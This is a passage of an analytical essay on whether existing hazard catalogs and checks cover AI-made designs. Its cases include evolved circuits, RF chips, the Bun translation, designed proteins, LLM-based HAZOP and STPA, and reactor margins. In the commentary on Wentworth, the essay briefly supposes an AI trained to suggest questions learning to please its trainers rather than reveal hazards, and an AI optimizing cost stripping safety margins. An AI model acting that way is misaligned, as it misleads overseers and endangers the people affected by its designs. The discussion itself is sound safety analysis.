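According to the argument's third premise, the most valuable AI designs will be unlike earlier artifacts. Existing computer-made designs allow a partial check. A design can be new in its parts, its architecture or its working principle, and the patent record suggests that human inventors mostly change the architecture. Computers have sometimes gone further, and one of their strangest designs dates from 1996.

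### A circuit that used the quirks of one chip

Adrian Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit. The algorithm scores a batch of random designs, copies the best ones with small changes, and repeats this many times. Thompson scored every candidate on a real chip instead of in a simulation (*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, 1996). The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which has a grid of logic cells that software can rewire.

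The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), after thousands of generations it could do so without external components or a clock, the steady pulse that synchronizes ordinary digital circuits.

The finished circuit occupied a square of 100 cells. Some had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. These cells probably affected their neighbors through the silicon or the power supply. The circuit also performed worse in another area of the same chip and outside the narrow temperature range in which it had evolved.

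The circuit used mass-produced parts, but its architecture and some of the way it worked were unfamiliar. Thompson could still check it against its specification by feeding it the two tones. The usual ways of examining a digital circuit were much less useful, because they rely on cells affecting each other only through wires and in step with a clock. An engineer who trusted the wiring diagram would have damaged the circuit by removing the cells that seemed idle.

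### An antenna that passed ordinary tests

NASA's evolved antenna looked like a bent paper clip but was much easier to check. In *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, Lohn, Hornby and Linden report using two evolutionary algorithms to design antennas for the three satellites of the Space Technology 5 mission. The requirements changed while the first antennas were in flight-qualification testing. After small changes to the algorithms, the team designed, built and tested two new antennas within a month. One of them flew on the satellites, which NASA launched in March 2006.

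Engineers chose the antenna's basic form, a single wire, and the algorithm set the bends. Even if nobody could explain each bend, the antenna worked on the same principle as any other wire antenna. Engineers can test an antenna of any shape by measuring its signal in every direction, shaking it as a rocket would and putting it in a vacuum.

The two projects also scored their candidates differently. A simulator scored the antennas, so a candidate could gain only from effects that the simulator included. A candidate could have exploited an error in the simulator, but the engineers would have noticed when they measured the real antenna and it missed its predicted performance. Thompson scored his candidates on a physical chip, so they could gain from anything that happened on it, including effects that no engineer had described.

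### Radio chips that resemble QR codes

Wireless devices need chips that send and receive radio signals. Karahan, Liu and colleagues explain in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* that designing these chips can take years of expertise, hand-crafted circuits and ready-made templates for the metal structures that guide the signals. Their Princeton-led team used deep learning to design such structures without the templates, and the results look random. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," the lead researcher, Kaushik Sengupta, says in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. The prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency, according to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*.

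Sengupta's remark makes the chips sound less familiar than they are. They combine standard electronic circuits with the new metal structures, and the physics of metal on silicon is well known. The new element is the arrangement of the metal. In one common format, the designer divides a small area into a grid of 18 by 18 tiles and fills each tile with metal or leaves it empty. The number of possible layouts is:

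2³²⁴ ≈ 3 × 10⁹⁷

The textbook layouts are a tiny part of this space, and nothing keeps an optimizer near them. In *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design* (2025), AI chooses the layout of the surrounding circuit as well as the metal, often with unintuitive results.

Engineers can simulate a tiled structure accurately, but the simulation predicts its behavior without explaining it. Zhou and Sengupta (2026), in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, note that when such a design misses its specification or changes after manufacture, engineers have no established way to find out why.

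One test examined whether a language model could supply the explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 was given the layouts as text, with no calculator or simulator, and asked for an equivalent circuit, a diagram of familiar components that together behave like the metal pattern. The model correctly identified which pieces of metal were connected in all 22 layouts, but its numbers were less reliable. On the layouts that an algorithm had optimized, it placed features about 16% too low in frequency, and it misjudged the intended frequency of all five designs meant for 40 GHz.

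Zhou and Sengupta then gave the model seven designs that had failed their specifications. For each, it could request five simulations and change at most 12 of the 324 tiles. It improved all seven and brought five within specification. An explanation that helps repair a design is probably also useful for checking one, so people may not have to keep using structures that nobody understands. But most of the model's errors in predicting impedance came from the equivalent circuits, not from the arithmetic, so an engineer who relied on those circuits could misunderstand the design.

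A radio chip can do harm in a limited number of ways, such as interfering with other devices, overheating, or failing inside something important like a car's radar. Engineers can check for the first two by measuring stray signals and heat, even if they don't know why the metal has the shape it does. Rare failures are harder to check for, because they may depend on details that nobody has thought to vary in testing. *Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (2026) warns that its simulated results are not enough for safety-critical use, which would also require expert review, manufacturing checks and physical tests.

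Small manufacturing differences don't always cause as much trouble as they did in Thompson's circuit. AI-designed, 3D-printed microwave devices keep working well despite them, according to the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design*.

### A program that kept its old tests

AI systems also produce large artifacts that are familiar in almost every respect. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which owns Bun. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate the program's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The translation was close to line by line, so the architecture stayed the same. Sumner says anyone who understands the original code can understand the new version.

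Almost all of Bun's existing checks carried over to the Rust translation. The tests were written in TypeScript, separate from the code they tested, so they ran unchanged. On one operating system, the suite had about 60,000 tests containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner adopted the translation only when every test passed on every platform, with none skipped or deleted. It was soon in use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found a version number in Anthropic's Claude Code that pointed to the unreleased Rust version.

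Moving the program from Zig to Rust automated the checks for some hazards in the catalog. The Zig version had repeated memory errors, such as using memory after releasing it. Rust's compiler catches many of these errors before the program runs, except in blocks marked "unsafe", which held about 4% of the new code.

The translation still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one case, a single line both performed a task and checked the result. Rust removes that type of check from the version that users receive, so that version no longer performed the task. In another, a temporary value left in the code cut the number of long file names the program could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

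One test gave the program a file with 25,000 nested levels and expected an error. The new version failed the test because it used less memory than the old one and read the file correctly. Tests written for an earlier design record how it behaved, which is usually but not always a good guide to what is safe.

Sumner's team kept looking for faults after the tests had passed. It carried out 11 rounds of security review and ran the program's parsers, which interpret files, 100 billion times on automatically generated inputs. Those runs led to about 15 proposed fixes. This is close to the best case for checking an AI's work, because the design was familiar, the list of checks was long, and the team could easily repeat every test. Even so, some faults reached users of the early versions.

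### Proteins that nature never made

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape. There are 20 common kinds of amino acid. Much of what a protein does in the body depends on what it sticks to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes general-purpose language models designing new proteins using reasoning and code.

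Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes of very small proteins meant to bind to five human proteins. A specialized program chose the amino acids, and two others selected which candidates to make. A partner company tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding. Of those 35, 18 were for one target and only one was for another.

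These proteins had new shapes and sequences, but they consist of ordinary amino acids and bind their targets in a familiar way, by fitting against them. People can follow part of the model's reasoning. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), the model first suggested how the two proteins might interact for one target, then wrote code to explore shapes that would allow it. Researchers could also specify where a protein should attach and how many coils it should have.

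This explains how a protein might bind to its target, but not what else in the body it might bind to. The researchers measured binding, which was the specification, but Faisal notes that they published no data on potency or toxicity. This is not a criticism of OpenAI, which calls the work a proof of concept, but a design can reach this stage before anyone has begun effect-checking.

Doctors already use drugs that block three of the five intended targets, PD-L1, VEGF-A and IL-17A, so the hazards of blocking them are already cataloged. Blocking PD-L1 can set off immune attacks on healthy organs, blocking VEGF-A can raise blood pressure, and blocking IL-17A can make some infections more likely. A company developing one of the new proteins against these targets into a medicine could use this knowledge, but it would have no existing list of the protein's unintended effects and would have to look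 for those in laboratory tests and clinical trials.

### Comparing a new protein with known allergens

Food regulators have a more formal catalog check. Suppose a company wants crops to produce an AI-designed protein that tastes sweet. A 2003 guideline on genetically modified plants from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the international food standards body, describes how to assess new proteins. Assessors compare the protein's amino acid sequence with those of known allergens. They treat an allergic cross-reaction as possible if more than 35% of the amino acids match over a stretch of at least 80.

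For a stretch of exactly 80:

35% of 80 = 28

so 29 matching positions are enough for a warning. The threshold has remained the international reference, although an expert panel of the European Food Safety Authority called in 2022 for a plan to modernize allergy assessment.

The comparison is one step among several. The table lists the main ones and what happens when the protein has no natural relatives.

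| Check | What it draws on | Result for a protein with no natural relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the gene | Which plants and animals cause allergies | There is no source organism |
| Sequence comparison | Allergens that researchers have identified from patients | Probably no match, whether or not the protein is safe |
| Blood serum tests | Antibodies from people allergic to the source or to a matching allergen | Nobody knows which patients' serum to use |
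| Digestion by pepsin, a stomach enzyme | The protein itself | The test works as usual |
| History of safe use | What people have eaten | There is none, so animal feeding studies may be necessary |

People with existing allergies are less likely to react to a protein that matches no known allergen. Someone allergic to peanuts reacts because antibodies recognize particular peanut proteins, and those antibodies are less likely to recognize a protein with a very different sequence. A reaction is still possible, because antibodies often recognize a patch on a protein's surface, and two proteins can have similar patches without a long stretch of similar sequence.

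Checkers can learn much less from the comparison about whether people could develop a new allergy to the protein. Two unrelated proteins match at any position about 6% of the time, so chance would produce about five matches in 80 positions. Real searches try many alignments and allow gaps, which raises the best score, but unrelated proteins usually stay below the threshold. A designed protein with no relatives would therefore probably pass the comparison even if it were a strong allergen.

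An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 10% of the new proteins under review would cause allergies. Among proteins from familiar families, the comparison flags 80% of the allergens and 5% of the harmless ones. For a familiar protein with no match:

chance of allergy = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2%

Among proteins with no natural relatives, suppose the comparison flags only 2% of the allergens and 1% of the harmless ones. Then:

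chance of allergy = (0.10 × 0.98) / (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 10%

Finding no match cuts the risk by almost four-fifths in the familiar case but barely changes it in the unfamiliar one, although the regulator would receive the same "no match found" report in both.

The 80-amino-acid window can also be longer than the designed protein. If a protein has only 60 amino acids, a checker who still required 29 matches would be asking for 48% identity instead of 35%, and would miss some similarities that would count in a longer protein.

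One possible defense of the comparison is that known food allergens belong to a small number of protein families, so a protein outside all of them may be safer than average. This argument is reasonable for a natural protein from an unusual plant but weaker for a designed one, because the pattern comes from proteins that people have eaten and may not hold for shapes that evolution never produced.

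In addition to the comparison, the Codex procedure uses two tests that do not need a catalog entry for the protein. A protein unlike anything people have safely eaten can require additional testing through feeding studies. Pepsin digestion can be tested on a designed protein as on any other, although some allergens digest easily and some harmless proteins do not. But feeding studies in rats are poor at detecting allergies that a small share of people would develop after months of exposure.

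### Why easily checked designs came first

All of these designs belong to known classes of product, and almost all use known materials in ways that engineers or biologists broadly understand. Thompson's circuit, a laboratory demonstration, comes closest to what the third premise predicts. On this evidence, existing hazard catalogs usually cover most of an AI-made design.

However, the sample over-represents designs that are easy to check. An optimizer needs a score for each candidate, so AI design has advanced fastest where a simulator, a laboratory test or a test suite can provide one quickly and at low cost. Researchers have had less success where scoring is slow or expensive, and those areas may include the more ambitious designs Wentworth and Yudkowsky have in mind, such as a new kind of fusion generator. This bias could persist. If AI systems continue to need such scores, their designs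 will continue to come with at least some tests.

Those tests mostly measure whether a design meets its specification. The antenna's score reflected how well it met the mission's requirements, and the proteins were first tested in the laboratory for binding to their targets. Better scoring would let an AI produce more designs that meet their specifications without making their side effects easier to find. If a laboratory can test binding in a week but needs years to detect a slow toxic effect, faster design lengthens the queue for toxicity testing.

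The translation of Bun suggests that an AI's most valuable work can be familiar. Sumner estimates that the translation would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, and that the AI cost about $165,000. Much of the economic value of AI design could come from doing familiar work quickly, and hazard catalogs already exist for that work.

By contrast, much of the radio chips' advantage came from abandoning familiar templates. Gruet (2026), in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, describes a similar project at the University of Southern California as reaching designs that traditional engineering never could. Engineers can sometimes choose how far to depart from familiar designs. Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss* reports that the Princeton framework lets them give up some performance for a layout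 that is easier to interpret. A regulator could require the more interpretable layout for critical equipment, but a company competing on battery life would have a reason to reject it.

How far an AI's designs depart from familiar ones may depend more on how it tests them than on how capable it is. An AI that works in simulators built from known physics can produce strange shapes, but their intended performance will depend on effects that people have already described. If it directs a laboratory that mixes real chemicals and keeps whatever works, it can use effects that nobody has noticed, as Thompson's algorithm did with 100 cells of an ordinary chip.

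## Whether an AI can list the hazards of its own design

Premise 4 holds that only experience can supply a list of hazards. The last reply to it is that an AI that knows enough to produce a radical design may also know enough to write its hazard catalog. Thompson's evolutionary algorithm could not have listed the hazards of its own circuit, because it had no account of why the circuit worked. But a language model that reasons its way to a protein can at least answer questions about the result.

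An AI can list the hazards of its own design only if someone asks the right question about the design, the AI answers it correctly, and people can confirm the answer. An AI could succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. In the fusion story, GPT-N had the right answer, but nobody asked the question. A chemist in 1930 could have asked what leaked CFCs would do high in the atmosphere, but would have had no way to find out.

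### Getting the question asked

In the comments under *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, Wentworth argues that an AI able to reason about things too complicated for people has to make sure for itself that its output is safe. When a designer removes a danger, there is one chance of making a mistake. When users have to spot the danger, there is a new chance every time. If a careful user overlooks something serious in 1% of designs, then over 100 designs:

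chance of at least one oversight = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Wentworth later stated the requirement more generally, saying that as an AI becomes able to build more complicated things, it also has to get better at noticing subtle problems.

The commenter who pointed to falling accident rates agrees that AI will eventually do most of this work. People could gradually hand more of the checking to AI, but the commenter thinks the full handover may come well after advanced AI arrives, and with its help. The disagreement is largely about timing. If AI systems improve at design faster than at checking, people will have to rely on their own questions just as designs become unfamiliar.

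Another participant, in a discussion of brain-like AI, proposed ordinary remedies such as mandatory courses on brainstorming unintended consequences, structured interviews, and red teams (groups assigned to find what is wrong with a plan). The participant added that people could not solve the problem completely this way, but neither could any AI, because no AI will be omniscient. Like HAZOP's guide words, these remedies would probably have revealed the bomb, but they would not have supplied the missing chemistry of CFCs.

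A simpler remedy is for the user to ask a broader question. One commenter wondered what GPT-N would say if asked whether sharing the plans was a good idea. A user can ask that without having thought of weapons, and a truthful GPT-N would presumably mention them. Another suggestion is for the AI to raise the matter without being asked, and to keep talking with the user until it is clear that the user understands and approves of the consequences for society. In both cases the AI has to work out which specific dangers matter.

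The commenter who proposed the broader question also saw a limit to it. If the AI says that no one could turn the design into a bomb, asking has not helped a user who cannot evaluate its reasons. Wentworth agrees and adds two problems. People tend to trust a source on unfamiliar subjects even after catching its errors on familiar ones. An AI trained to suggest good questions may also learn to suggest whatever its trainers rate highly, which could differ from what reveals hazards. Engineers usually correct mistakes by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again, as *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes, but they cannot take back published plans.

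### Warnings are easier to confirm than all-clears

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is more optimistic about confirming answers. In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's essay, he argued that verifying a proposal is much easier than coming up with it in almost every field of research. Arithmetic provides a simple example. Someone looking for the factors of 8,633 by trying each prime number in turn would need 24 divisions, but can confirm an answer with one multiplication:

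89 × 97 = 8,633

The advantage disappears when the answer is that there is nothing to find. Even if an AI had already said that 8,641 has no factors other than 1 and itself, a person confirming this by the same method would have to do all 24 divisions.

Similarly, physicists can check a warning that someone could turn the generator into a bomb by examining each step of the procedure that comes with it. They have no such steps to examine when the claim is that the generator has no other hazards. That claim is also harder to confirm than the one about 8,641, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong.

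Suppose an honest AI had warned in 1930 that Freon would destroy ozone. Chemists did not know the mechanism, but they could have tested its steps in a laboratory by checking whether ultraviolet light breaks up the gas and whether the chlorine it releases destroys ozone. An AI could therefore add to a catalog hazards that people would not have thought of but can confirm. Christiano's argument supports this part of the reply, but it gives much less support to the idea that people could confirm the AI's catalog is complete.

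### What language models find and miss

Researchers began giving hazard analysis to chatbots soon after ChatGPT appeared. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT for STPA of an emergency braking system and a system for managing electricity demand, and concluded that it might be inadequate without human intervention. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM on their own. Neither model considered the system as a whole or built on its earlier answers. These results are mainly of historical interest, because models have improved so much since.

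In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o, the same diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments and compared the results with an expert's worksheet. All four scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid, so a worksheet can resemble an expert's and still be of little use. The models also relied too heavily on procedures as safeguards.

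Newer tools use ordinary software to list the possibilities, so the model cannot omit any of them. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which software creates a blank entry for each pairing of a command with one of STPA's four kinds of unsafe control action. The model has to fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) also combines components and unsafe actions systematically. Across models, its method found about 92% of the unsafe control actions, along with redundant and spurious ones. The paper treats STPA as a closed-world task, so the 92% does not measure how well a model would find hazards that its source document leaves out.

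The largest comparison with experts, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 3,000 cases that safety engineers had analyzed in industrial projects, and used 1,000 of them for the final scores. Each case concerned a car that produces driving force when it should not. The models had to describe what could happen in a given situation, who was at risk and how serious the risk was.

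The models were very good at naming the people at risk, with most scores above 0.9 out of 1. No model scored above 0.2 for tracing the chain of events in the particular situation. They often left out details such as a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility. In one example, the engineers described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 meters ahead, while the model described a straight road and gave no distance. The scenario as printed does not mention a hill, so the low score may partly reflect information the model never had.

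The models were also poor at rating risk. The automotive standard's scale runs from QM, which requires only ordinary quality management, up through A, B, C and D, the most demanding level. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives each level equal weight. The models wrongly chose QM 14.9% of the time when the engineers had assigned a level from A to C, and 41.0% of the time when the researchers asked them to write out their reasoning first. Someone who used these ratings to decide which hazards to examine would have skipped many that mattered.

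Wu and colleagues told the models in advance what the malfunction was, so the test does not show whether the models would have identified it on their own. GPT-5.5 is also older than the GPT-6 models that designed the proteins, and newer models may do better.

Another experiment suggests how much models depend on existing catalogs. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* describes a language model that writes reports on aircraft engine faults.

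In this 2026 paper, giving the model an existing FMEA raised its coverage of the known causal chains from 0.343 to 0.706. The comparison exaggerates the effect because the score counts chains from the FMEA, so the model had in effect seen some of the answers. Without the FMEA, the model found only about a third of the chains even for a familiar kind of machine, and a radical design would have no FMEA to supply.

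### A plant whose designer wrote the HAZOP

In *ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026), AI agents, all running Claude Opus 5.5, turned a short brief into a preliminary design for a plant making 1,500 tonnes of ammonia a day from natural gas. They then analyzed the plant's hazards in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). The design sessions cost $224, including about $12 for the HAZOP.

In one HAZOP entry, a temperature controller reads too low, so the furnace burns too much fuel and its tubes overheat and rupture. The design had a high-temperature alarm, but the agents did not count it as a safeguard because it belonged to the control loop that had failed. They recommended an independent shutdown. The DC-10's designers needed the same kind of reasoning about shared causes for its three hydraulic systems.

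Other agents reviewed the work, recorded 93 findings and sent work back 13 times. One finding was that the designers had not considered a burst tube in heat exchangers with very different pressures on each side. But the reviewers used the same model as the designers, and no independent engineer has examined the plant. The study therefore shows that an AI can find some faults in its own design, though it does not measure what share it finds.

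Schweidtmann also tested the 466 automatic rules that check the plant's files. These rules resemble a hazard catalog because each one checks for a particular known problem. They caught all 19 faults that the testers had planted with the rules in mind. A separate AI session then planted 12 faults without seeing the rules, and the rules caught only four. They missed a changed setting that would make a valve open on failure. Because the sample is so small, the true detection rate for faults of this kind could plausibly be from about 10% to 65%.

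In another trial, an AI agent raised the plant's capacity by 20% while the pipes stayed the same size. No rule covered this problem, so checking the design against the rules found no errors. The agent itself reported that 36 pipes would exceed their design velocities and that it would not trust its own cost estimate.

Making ammonia from natural gas is one of the best-documented processes in chemical engineering. Schweidtmann warns that new processes lack the data on reactions and materials that the calculations need, and that the rules reflect established practice. For both reasons, an AI's HAZOP of a radically new plant would be less reliable than its HAZOP of an ammonia plant.

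### The flaws in PHP

Models have also found dangers that people had missed in widely used products. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, issued emergency patches for two critical flaws that AI had found before attackers did. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) calls the discovery one of the most consequential AI has made in security.

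Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that researchers working with AI took a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers and turned it into working exploits in two weeks. The PHP flaws allowed remote code execution, in which an outsider runs commands on someone else's computer. Security catalogs have listed ways of doing this for decades, so neither the bug nor the type of danger was new.

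The case is good evidence that AI can raise a question people have missed and answer it correctly. The answer was easy to confirm, because anyone who runs a working exploit can see the danger. But PHP is an old program with an extensive hazard catalog, and the AI was looking for a kind of harm that people had already named. The case gives little evidence about whether an AI could recognize an unfamiliar kind of harm in a new material or chemical process.

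### When the designer and the checker miss the same thing

An AI that overlooks a hazard while designing something may overlook it again while listing the hazards. If it wrongly believes an electrolyte is stable, it will choose that electrolyte and also leave its breakdown off the list. Asking the same model to check again may catch careless slips but is unlikely to correct a mistaken belief about chemistry.

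Models from different companies can also miss the same hazards. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave readings from physical sensors to five models, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All five nearly always noticed when one reading passed its safety limit. None gave a precautionary warning when several readings were high at once but each stayed below its limit. These were older models, and one was very small, so newer ones may not share this weakness. It is still worrying for novel designs, because their hazards often come from combinations of conditions.

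A second model finds fewer of the hazards the first one missed if the two share errors. Suppose a design has 1,000 hazards and each model misses 100. If their errors are independent, both models miss about 10 of them. But if 60 of the hazards depend on effects that are in neither model's training data, both miss those 60 and about two more by chance. The second model still catches about 38 of the 100 hazards the first missed, but about 62 remain undiscovered, roughly six times as many as with independent errors.

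A second model is more useful if it works from the drawings and test data without reading the designer's explanation first. An explanation that wrongly calls the electrolyte stable could mislead the model, much as a reassuring description of the software misled the Mars Polar Lander's engineers.

People face a similar problem when they read an AI's hazard list before making their own. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that the list narrows their search because they adopt its categories, spend most of their time checking its entries, and doubt themselves when they think of a hazard it lacks. Siddique estimates, without measuring it, that only 30% to 40% of their effort goes into looking for anything new. The paper also cites an experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

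Siddique argues that these effects multiply. Suppose an engineer and an AI would each find 60% of a design's hazards, and their errors are independent. If they work separately and combine their lists:

share found = 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%

Now suppose the engineer reads the AI's list first, and the three effects reduce the engineer's chance of finding a hazard missing from it to 80%, 40% and 70% of what it would have been. The chance falls from 60% to about 13%:

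share found = 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.13 ≈ 65%

The percentages are invented, but they show why engineers should write their own list before opening the AI's. This takes longer, and managers who have seen an AI finish a list in minutes may be reluctant to allow the extra time. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, report producing about 200 rows of a HAZOP worksheet in 20 minutes. An engineer who spent five minutes on each row would need almost 17 hours to check them all.

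### Testing the hazards an AI predicts

Physical tests do not depend on a model's assumptions, so they can reveal errors that a second model would repeat. An AI's predictions can also make tests much shorter. For example, they could shorten testing of the home battery whose electrolyte begins to produce a poisonous gas after ten years. HAZOP and STPA teams would miss this hazard because nobody knew about the compound responsible.

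If an AI named the compound, chemists could look for it in year-old cells, where it would make up 0.2% of the electrolyte. They could also add it to fresh cells until it made up 2% of the electrolyte, then charge the cells and measure the gas. This experiment would take perhaps a few days and replace a ten-year wait, and the chemists could trust the result without following the AI's reasoning.

Tests can also show how well the AI understands its own design. Engineers could ask it to predict 30 measurements that nobody has taken, including some under unusual conditions, and then take them. If all 30 were correct, the 3/t rule, with t counting predictions instead of hours, would put the AI's error rate on similar predictions below about 10%, with 95% confidence. This would not show that the AI's hazard list was complete, because the engineers would have tested only what they or the AI had thought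 to measure. But if the tests revealed a harmful effect that was not on the list, the engineers would know the list was incomplete while they could still change the prototype.

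## Approving a design that has no service record

Hazard analysis, testing and an AI's own warnings can each add entries to a hazard catalog, but none can show that the catalog is complete. An engineer who still has to decide on a new kind of design can try to limit the damage from an unlisted hazard. Bounding caps something an accident would need, such as stored energy, a quantity of poison or the ability to spread. Margin is spare capacity that can absorb a problem nobody has identified. Staged use exposes a few people first, and their experience starts to fill in what the catalog is missing.

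Bounding replaces a question about unknown effects with a limit that people can test. An inspector can confirm that a device holds no more than 2 grams of a new coolant without knowing how the coolant might escape. If the smallest harmful dose is 100 milligrams, then:

people harmed ≤ amount released / smallest harmful dose = 2,000 / 100 = 20

The bound covers leaks, fires and accidents that nobody has imagined. But it depends on the harmful dose, which nobody knows for a new substance. Engineers can assume a pessimistic value, as the Manhattan Project physicists did for nitrogen reactions, but the permitted amount may then be too small for cooling.

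### Spare tubes at Hanford

The B reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, was the first full-scale reactor for making plutonium. The chemical company DuPont designed it to run at 250 megawatts. An earlier reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was designed for only 1 megawatt, according to the Department of Energy's *Reactor Operations*. At Hanford, uranium fuel sat in aluminum tubes that ran through a block of graphite, and river water flowed through the tubes to cool the fuel. Calculations indicated that 1,500 tubes would be enough, but DuPont built 2,004, about a third more.

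Operators began loading fuel on September 13, 1944, and started the reactor at 10:48 p.m. on September 26, according to the Department of Energy (2020). About a day later the power began to fall, and the reaction eventually stopped.

A reactor runs steadily only if the neutrons from each fission cause, on average, one more fission. Splitting uranium produces a form of iodine that turns into xenon-135 over several hours. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons about 70 times as strongly as any previously known substance. Once enough of it had built up, too few neutrons remained to keep the reaction going.

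Operators had loaded 901 tubes by then. With these, the reactor could run continuously at only about 3 megawatts, roughly 1% of its design power, according to *MDH B4V06P01 X10 Operation*, a volume of the Manhattan Project's official history. Physicists predicted that it would reach 216 megawatts with all 2,004 tubes, because a larger core has more neutrons to spare. They expected further gains as the reactor's own neutrons turned impurities into substances that absorb fewer neutrons. Operators filled the remaining tubes and reached 250 megawatts in February 1945. In the Nuclear Museum's *Dale Babcock’s Interview (1986)*, Babcock, a DuPont chemist, guesses that 1,500 tubes would at first have allowed perhaps 100 megawatts, though he would not dispute an estimate of 200.

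Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the Hanford reactor's extra tubes. Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up* credits DuPont's Hood Worthington, who added a third more tubes as normal practice in chemical engineering. The Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room* credits George Graves, another DuPont engineer. Babcock recalls pressing for them with the physicist John Wheeler, because small design changes kept using up the spare neutrons. Some scientists complained that DuPont was too cautious, according to *The Manhattan Project*. These accounts are compatible, since one reserve can cover many problems and its supporters did not have to agree on its purpose.

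The designers had partly anticipated the xenon problem. They had provided spare capacity for fission products that might absorb neutrons, without knowing which ones would, according to *Calculation of xenon in a Hanford pile* (1952). Wheeler had calculated that a fission product would cause serious trouble only if it absorbed neutrons about three times as strongly as any known substance. He and Babcock went to Oak Ridge to look for signs of this in the smaller reactor, but the operators there had not calibrated their measurements well enough to tell. The spare capacity worked even though the question had not been settled beforehand.

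The official history adds that if xenon had absorbed neutrons even more strongly, the experimental reactors would probably have revealed the effect. This suggests choosing a margin that covers the largest effect earlier tests could have missed. Doing so requires estimating what those tests could detect, and the tests at Oak Ridge detected less than they might have.

The extra tubes also created a danger after a shutdown. Once the xenon decayed, the core had far more spare neutrons than its designers had planned for, so its power could rise much faster. Operators could control it safely because DuPont had also installed nine control rods, although about three had seemed necessary.

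The tubes did not help with every problem. Neutrons slowly made the graphite expand, which bent the tubes. In 1946 the operators shut down the B reactor, partly to keep all three Hanford reactors from reaching their limits at the same time. The designers had also not anticipated that irradiated graphite could store energy and might release it explosively.

An AI told to minimize cost would probably have removed the 504 tubes that no calculation showed were needed. People who want such a margin have to write it into the specification.

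### New rules for a new battery

When the FAA finds that its ordinary rules do not cover a novel feature of an aircraft, it writes "special conditions" for it. For example, Boeing planned to use large lithium-ion batteries in its 787 airliner, but the FAA's battery rules dated from 1965, with additions in the late 1970s after fires in nickel-cadmium batteries. In its *Special Conditions* (2007), the FAA acknowledged that these rules were inadequate and that airlines had little experience with lithium-ion batteries. It therefore took its list of hazards from the experience of phone and electric-vehicle makers: overcharging, excessive discharging, and flammable contents.

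Two of the nine new conditions applied directly to what later happened. One required a design that ruled out self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature or pressure. The other required protection against the most heat the battery could produce during a short circuit, including one in a single cell. The FAA had identified the hazard but accepted inadequate evidence that the battery met the conditions.

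The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, traced the mistake to Boeing's safety assessment. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing assumed that a short circuit inside one cell would make only that cell vent (release gas through its pressure seal) and would not start a fire. Boeing relied mainly on a single test in November 2006, in which the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a nail into one of the eight cells of an early version. Smoke came out, and the neighboring cells warmed up but did not vent.

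Boeing also predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours, based on GS Yuasa's record of about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, none of which had failed. The record may have been long enough to support that prediction. Assuming each cell had run for three years, their combined use would equal 46 million hours of running an eight-cell battery. By the 3/t rule, the failure rate would then have been below one in 15 million battery hours. But the investigators found no documented comparison between industrial use and use on an airplane, where the electrical loads, vibration and changes in altitude could differ.

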